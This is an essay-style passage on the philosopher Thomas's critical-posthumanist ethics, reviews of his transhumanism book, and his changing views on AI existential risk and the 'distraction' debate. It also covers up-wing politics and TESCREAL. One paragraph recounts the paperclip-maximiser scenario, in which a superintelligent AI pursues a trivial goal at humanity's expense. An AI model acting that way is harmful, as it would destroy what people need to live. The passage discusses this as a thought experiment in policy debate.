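Thomas's ethics comes mostly from critical posthumanism, whose main target is the humanist idea of "Man". The philosopher Rosi Braidotti traces this figure from Protagoras, who called man the measure of all things, to Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of Vitruvian Man. The figure is European, male, able-bodied and rational. People who differed from it often counted as less than fully human, and animals had almost no moral standing.

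Transhumanists hope to build something better than Man. Critical posthumanists want people to stop using Man as a standard and to recognise how much they depend on one another, on other species and on machines. They don't reject humanism altogether. Braidotti says it helped to justify genocides but also inspired hopes of freedom.

Thomas calls his ethics "Virtual Relational Anthropaporia". "Relational" refers to this mutual dependence and to the compassion that Thomas thinks it calls for. "Virtual" extends that compassion into the future. "Anthropaporia" combines the Greek word for a human being with "aporia", a puzzle with no solution, so it presumably means that nobody can settle what a human being is or ought to become.

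Adorno's minimal ethics fits this uncertainty, since it asks people only to refuse what is plainly inhuman.

Suppose a health service has to decide whether to offer an implant that improves memory. In chapter 3 Thomas borrows three levels of analysis from Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz, the authors of *The Techno-Human Condition*, and they show roughly what the ethics would require:

- Does the implant do its job?
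- What will employers, schools and insurers do once many people have one?
- How might it affect the planet as a whole, where prediction mostly fails?

Thomas thinks transhumanists usually stop after the first question. He would want the health service to hear from more of the people affected, including those who don't want an implant, and to consider other species. If the implant seemed likely to turn some people into mere resources for others, that would be a reason to stop. Otherwise the service should proceed cautiously and keep its options open.

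Szczęch objects that anyone who tries to take every affected being into account may never reach a decision. They might even hand the problem to a single judge that could weigh so many interests, such as an advanced AI, which is the kind of authority critical posthumanists reject. Indecision seems the more likely danger. A patient with a failing memory would benefit from the implant now, whereas the pressure on other people is uncertain and lies in the future. Adorno's principle is no more help here than it was with the student's pill. Caution also does harm, because the patient goes without the implant during the delay.

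### Reviews and endorsements

Nicolás Rojas-Cortés, a doctoral candidate in philosophy at the University of Chile, praises the book almost without reservation in *Thomas, A. (2024). The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, a 2024 review for the *Journal of Posthumanism*. Rojas-Cortés is tired of critics who merely fear for "human nature" and finds it refreshing that Thomas doesn't rely on that idea. Rojas-Cortés recommends the book as an introduction for newcomers and calls chapter 2, on capitalism, one of the most powerful critiques of transhumanism in the academic literature.

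Rojas-Cortés sums up the book's message as "there is no transhumanism without advanced capitalism". This goes further than Thomas's own history of the movement supports. In chapter 1, Thomas treats Haldane, Bernal and the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov as forerunners of transhumanism. Fedorov wanted science to resurrect the dead, and he condemned the capitalist plunder of nature. So the basic ideas can evidently exist without capitalism, even if today's movement depends on it.

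Szczęch, a philosopher at the Catholic University of Lublin, is also favourable overall, though more critical, and recommends the book to transhumanists as a way of sobering up. Szczęch thinks Thomas uses "transhumanism" as an umbrella term and misses a newer European branch, which dates from about 2022 and leaves individuals more freedom. Szczęch also complains that Thomas never explains what kind of pluralism he is defending and neglects the benefits of competition, such as longer and better lives.

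Szczęch also objects that the ruthless capitalism in the book is mainly American. The objection has some force, because European regulation could weaken the pressures Thomas describes. Yet Szczęch says the book has too few concrete examples and suggests adding Samsung, which has enormous political influence in South Korea. That would be a good example, and it would show that the problem is not only American.

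Szczęch is most disappointed by the ethics, which Thomas only outlines. Critical posthumanists are often criticized for taking other views apart without offering a definite alternative, and Szczęch thinks this applies to Thomas too. The implant case supports the criticism, since Thomas gives the health service good questions to ask but little help in weighing the answers.

The endorsements on the publisher's page for Thomas's book are warmer than the reviews. Torres calls the book "a must-read", and Jonathan Hay of the University of Chester calls it "a seminal intervention". In the acknowledgements, Thomas thanks Torres, Hay and a third endorser, the philosopher Alice Crary, for reading the thesis, related articles or drafts of the book. Nick Couldry, a fourth endorser, co-wrote the work on "data colonialism" that Thomas draws on in chapter 4.

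## Podcast and public comment on AI, 2022 to 2026

In 2019, while still working on the doctorate, Thomas spoke about transhumanism on *Thinking Allowed*, BBC Radio 4's social science programme, in an episode about immortality. The host, Laurie Taylor, interviewed Anya Bernstein of Harvard about Russian visionaries who hoped to overcome the limits of the body, and Thomas discussed who would benefit from technologies that promise the same. The episode aired no later than November 2019, when Jeremy Cherfas, a listener, recorded it in an online log entry, *Immortality* (2019).

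Thomas's own podcast, The A-Z of the Future, began on 1 December 2022, two weeks before he completed his thesis. The biography published with The Good Robot interview says the podcast explores 26 key topics, presumably one for each letter. The podcast's page lists seven episodes on only two topics, the last from 16 November 2023. Three are about the Anthropocene, the proposed name for a geological age shaped by human activity, and all three feature Erika Cudworth, one of Thomas's supervisors. The other four are about transhumanism. Thomas also co-runs IntoTheFuture, a company that develops creative projects about the future.

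Transhumanists feature prominently in those four. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Nick Bostrom, appears in all of them, and Anders Sandberg, Natasha Vita-More and James Hughes appear in some. Émile Torres, a former insider who became one of the movement's harshest critics, also appears in all four. *Transhumanism Part 3 Superintelligence* (2023) brought together Pearce, Hughes, Torres, the writer Calum Chace, Beth Singler, who studies AI and religion, and Braden Allenby, whose three levels of analysis Thomas later used in the book.

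### From fear of superintelligence to suspicion of the warnings

In the 2017 essay, Thomas wrote that people "quite rightly" felt trepidation about superintelligence. He said an AI that could redesign itself might quickly surpass humans, and asked whether one might destroy humankind in order to make as many paperclips as possible. In this standard example, a machine with a trivial goal could use up everything people need to live. Thomas also warned that states that distrust each other might race to build superintelligence, and cited the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea of superhuman intelligence as the "ultimate weapon".

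By January 2024, when The Conversation published his article on why transhumanism appeals to technology billionaires, Thomas was more suspicious of warnings about AI. He thought that both the promises and the perils of AI were "probably overstated" in the short term, and that AI companies had a lot to gain if people believed they were about to create utopia or destroy the world. The change probably has something to do with who was giving the warnings, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023. The 2024 article doesn't contradict his 2017 one, because in 2024 he wrote only about the short term, and in 2017 he gave no date of his own for superintelligence, only Ray Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 for the intelligence explosion.

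Thomas didn't say how long the short term was or which promises he meant, but his scepticism about them has aged badly. In November 2026, less than three years later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. AI still falls short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as Thomas defines it, a system that can do all the cognitive tasks a human can do and more. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of employees.

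The perils are harder to judge, since a disaster that hasn't happened may still be likely. But more capable AI can usually do more harm as well as more good, so if Thomas underestimated how capable AI would soon become, he probably underestimated the dangers too.

Thomas is right that companies have a motive to exaggerate. That is a good reason to check what they say, but it doesn't make the warnings false. How much companies gain from exaggerating is also unclear. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also point out that a company invites regulation when it frightens people about its own product.

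Thomas makes a stronger argument when he writes that, if AGI threatened human existence, everyone would bear the risk while the profits stayed private. Suppose a new model would earn its owners a fortune but had a one in a thousand chance of killing everybody. The owners would have some reason to be careful, since they would die too. But if they considered only themselves, they would ignore about eight billion other lives and accept more risk than the public would.

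That is an argument for governments to take existential risk seriously, which is in tension with Thomas's complaint that such risks draw attention from present harms. He connects the two by saying that a society that can't deal with the harms AI already causes is unlikely to cope with larger ones. This is plausible, because regulators would have to stand up to the same companies in both cases. It suggests they should start with present harms, though they would still have to prepare for larger ones.

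### The distraction argument

Thomas's version of the distraction argument is about regulation. He says AI companies rarely want to deal with the social and environmental damage they cause, and would benefit from getting governments to concentrate on possible existential risks "instead of actual social and environmental injustices". Many critics of the industry made similar arguments in 2023, mostly without evidence, and researchers have since tested parts of the idea.

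The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

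If the distraction argument were true of public opinion, people who read about extinction would have become less worried about immediate harms. The table shows how their ratings of those harms differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
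| Their impact (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six figures supports the argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. The rise of 0.18 was the only one of the six figures that remained clearly significant after the correction. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

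This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and it is not direct evidence about governments, which were Thomas's subject. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

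The best early evidence on governments comes from *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023). Grunewald looked at what happened after existential risk became a popular topic in the spring of 2023. That October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Organisations that work on present harms didn't lose their funding either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years.

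One of Grunewald's examples gives some support to Thomas's view that talk of existential risk is a distraction. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald replies that an international meeting should naturally concentrate on global dangers and leave local ones to national governments. This is reasonable, but the agenda would also look roughly like this if Thomas were right. Grunewald works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the existential-risk camp.

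Swoboda and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from later events. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies. It would be odd for this bill to be the one that failed if existential risk were a convenient distraction for the industry. The team accepts that there could be some trade-offs, since a rule about biased data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Risto Uuk, one of the team, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

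AI safety advocates have welcomed these results. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the Zurich experiments as close to definitive. It also quotes a retraction by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing AI hype, who once accepted the distraction argument. He now thinks it was wrong about both individual opinions and the campaigners who influence policy, because the two camps have often benefited from each other's work. The post in turn blames AI ethics for making politicians hostile to the word "safety". The experiments don't support that claim, since Hoes and Gilardi were testing the opposite effect.

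A focus on extinction may still distract campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilized the public for long, whereas concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. A campaign that spends its budget on extinction might therefore put less pressure on governments than it could have. A survey experiment would miss this because nobody's opinion would have changed.

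Alice Crary, the philosopher who endorsed Thomas's book, also makes this argument. She cited him on transhumanism in a March 2026 lecture, excerpted in Public Seminar (2026). She says that people who fear a rogue AI often try to block regulation of other harms, and quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's view that issues such as racial justice are less "existentially serious" than a machine takeover. Hinton's remark shows how he ranks the dangers, but not that he or anyone else has blocked a law.

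### Up wing and down wing

Thomas made a broader political argument in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, which the *Rivista Italiana di Filosofia Politica* published on 18 November 2025. It is about the idea that politics has a vertical axis as well as a left-right one. "Up-wingers" want technology to free people from natural limits, while "down-wingers" stress how much people depend on the natural world and on one another. Thomas places himself among the down-wingers.

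The idea goes back to F. M. Esfandiary (1930–2000), a futurist who changed his name to FM-2030 because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. In *Upwingers* (1973), he complained that the left and right only tried to improve life within the human predicament, whereas an up-winger regarded no predicament as permanent. Thomas replies that nobody can leave politics behind in this way, because someone has to decide which changes count as enhancements, and for whom.

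In 2014 Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska used the idea to forecast that the parties of the future would be risk-taking transhumanists and cautious environmentalists. In a 2017 essay, Thomas called this a false dichotomy because people who want to conquer the skies will probably need a healthy Earth first. In 2025 he found the axis useful for describing the technology industry, but he still didn't want it to replace older questions about power and equality.

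Thomas traces the split between up-wingers and down-wingers to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which emerged in the 1940s. Here he relies on Dan Zimmer, whose book on up and down politics is forthcoming. Cybernetics made it possible to describe a cell, a family, a company and a computer program all as systems that process information to keep themselves in order. Zimmer thinks this led up-wingers to emphasize information and down-wingers to emphasize the larger system.

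If what matters about a human brain, for example, is its pattern of information, a computer might one day run the same pattern and the person might never have to die. But if the brain is one part of a larger system, it depends on a body, which depends on food, soil and a stable climate, and a copy of the pattern would leave most of that out. According to Zimmer, up-wingers therefore prize intelligence and down-wingers prize wisdom.

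Thomas had made the same complaint in an interview with Eleanor Drage, which The Good Robot released on 13 May 2025. He said that transhumanism reduces life to information processing and intelligence, which he called a kind of "IQ fetishism". According to The Good Robot's summary, he also thinks transhumanists are obsessed with extremes and expect AI to bring either radical abundance or total extinction. This is a fair warning that such predictions leave out other possibilities, such as an AI that works exactly as its owners intend and makes them much richer than everyone else. It doesn't show that abundance or extinction is unlikely, since an extreme prediction can be correct.

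In the 2025 article, Thomas links up-wing ideas to authoritarian politics through three themes: scale, exit and hierarchy. Scale is the longtermist habit of weighing present suffering against an enormous future, which Thomas had already criticized in the book. Bostrom, for instance, calculated that humanity loses about 10²⁹ potential lives for every second it fails to colonize the local supercluster of galaxies. Exit is the wish to escape shared problems in a rocket, a bunker or a private territory with its own laws. Hierarchy is the ranking of people by intelligence, which makes it easier to think that most people are unfit to govern themselves.

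The link is clearest in neoreaction, a movement that wants to break up democratic states into private ones run by monarchs or chief executives. The investor Peter Thiel has backed both its best-known writer, Curtis Yarvin, and transhumanist organisations, and has said he no longer believes "freedom and democracy are compatible". Thomas also suggests that Yarvin's slogan "Retire All Government Employees" inspired Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. The evidence for this is weaker, and some of Thomas's account of Musk's role comes from an anonymous memorandum.

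Up-wing ideas don't have to lead in this direction. Thomas mentions the socialists Haldane and Bernal, and he says the authoritarian right has taken over the up wing like a parasite. He also admits that authoritarian politicians win votes with nationalism and hostility to immigrants, not with promises of immortality. So in the article he explains more about what some billionaires want than about why voters support the politicians those billionaires back.

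Thomas also discusses effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AGI as fast as possible with no regulation, and says that its members deny existential risk because they can't bear the thought of government intervention. If that is right, at least part of the industry sees talk of extinction as a threat to its interests, which is a problem for the 2024 article, where Thomas thought companies stood to gain from it. Both could be true if large companies can afford safety rules that would ruin smaller rivals, but Thomas doesn't make that argument in either article.

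### TESCREAL and its critics

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use a narrower label, TESCREAL, for much of what Thomas calls the up wing. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they see as related ideologies behind the pursuit of AGI. The Critical Posthumanism Network's entry on transhumanism, which cites Thomas's podcast and book, presents transhumanism as the source of the other six. Thomas cites Gebru and Torres's paper in the 2025 article. In 2024, Crary and Torres hosted *How (Not) to Build a Bunker*, a New School for Social Research symposium in New York against the rush to build AGI, and Thomas spoke there.

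Some critics doubt that the TESCREAL label explains anything. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes the beliefs as only loosely connected and asks whether the acronym helps readers understand anything about Silicon Valley. Hughes, a progressive transhumanist, has an obvious interest in not being grouped with Thiel. He and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the label from the left in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They discussed it on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), where they also argued for an alternative futurism.

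In the 1990s Bostrom, Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped to found the rationalist movement, all belonged to the Extropians' mailing list. But people with a common background can want opposite things. Yudkowsky thinks governments should halt advanced AI research, by bombing data centres if necessary, while the investor Marc Andreessen, whom Thomas also counts as an up-winger, lists existential risk among the enemies of progress. A reader could not guess from either label which of them supports a law to slow AI down.
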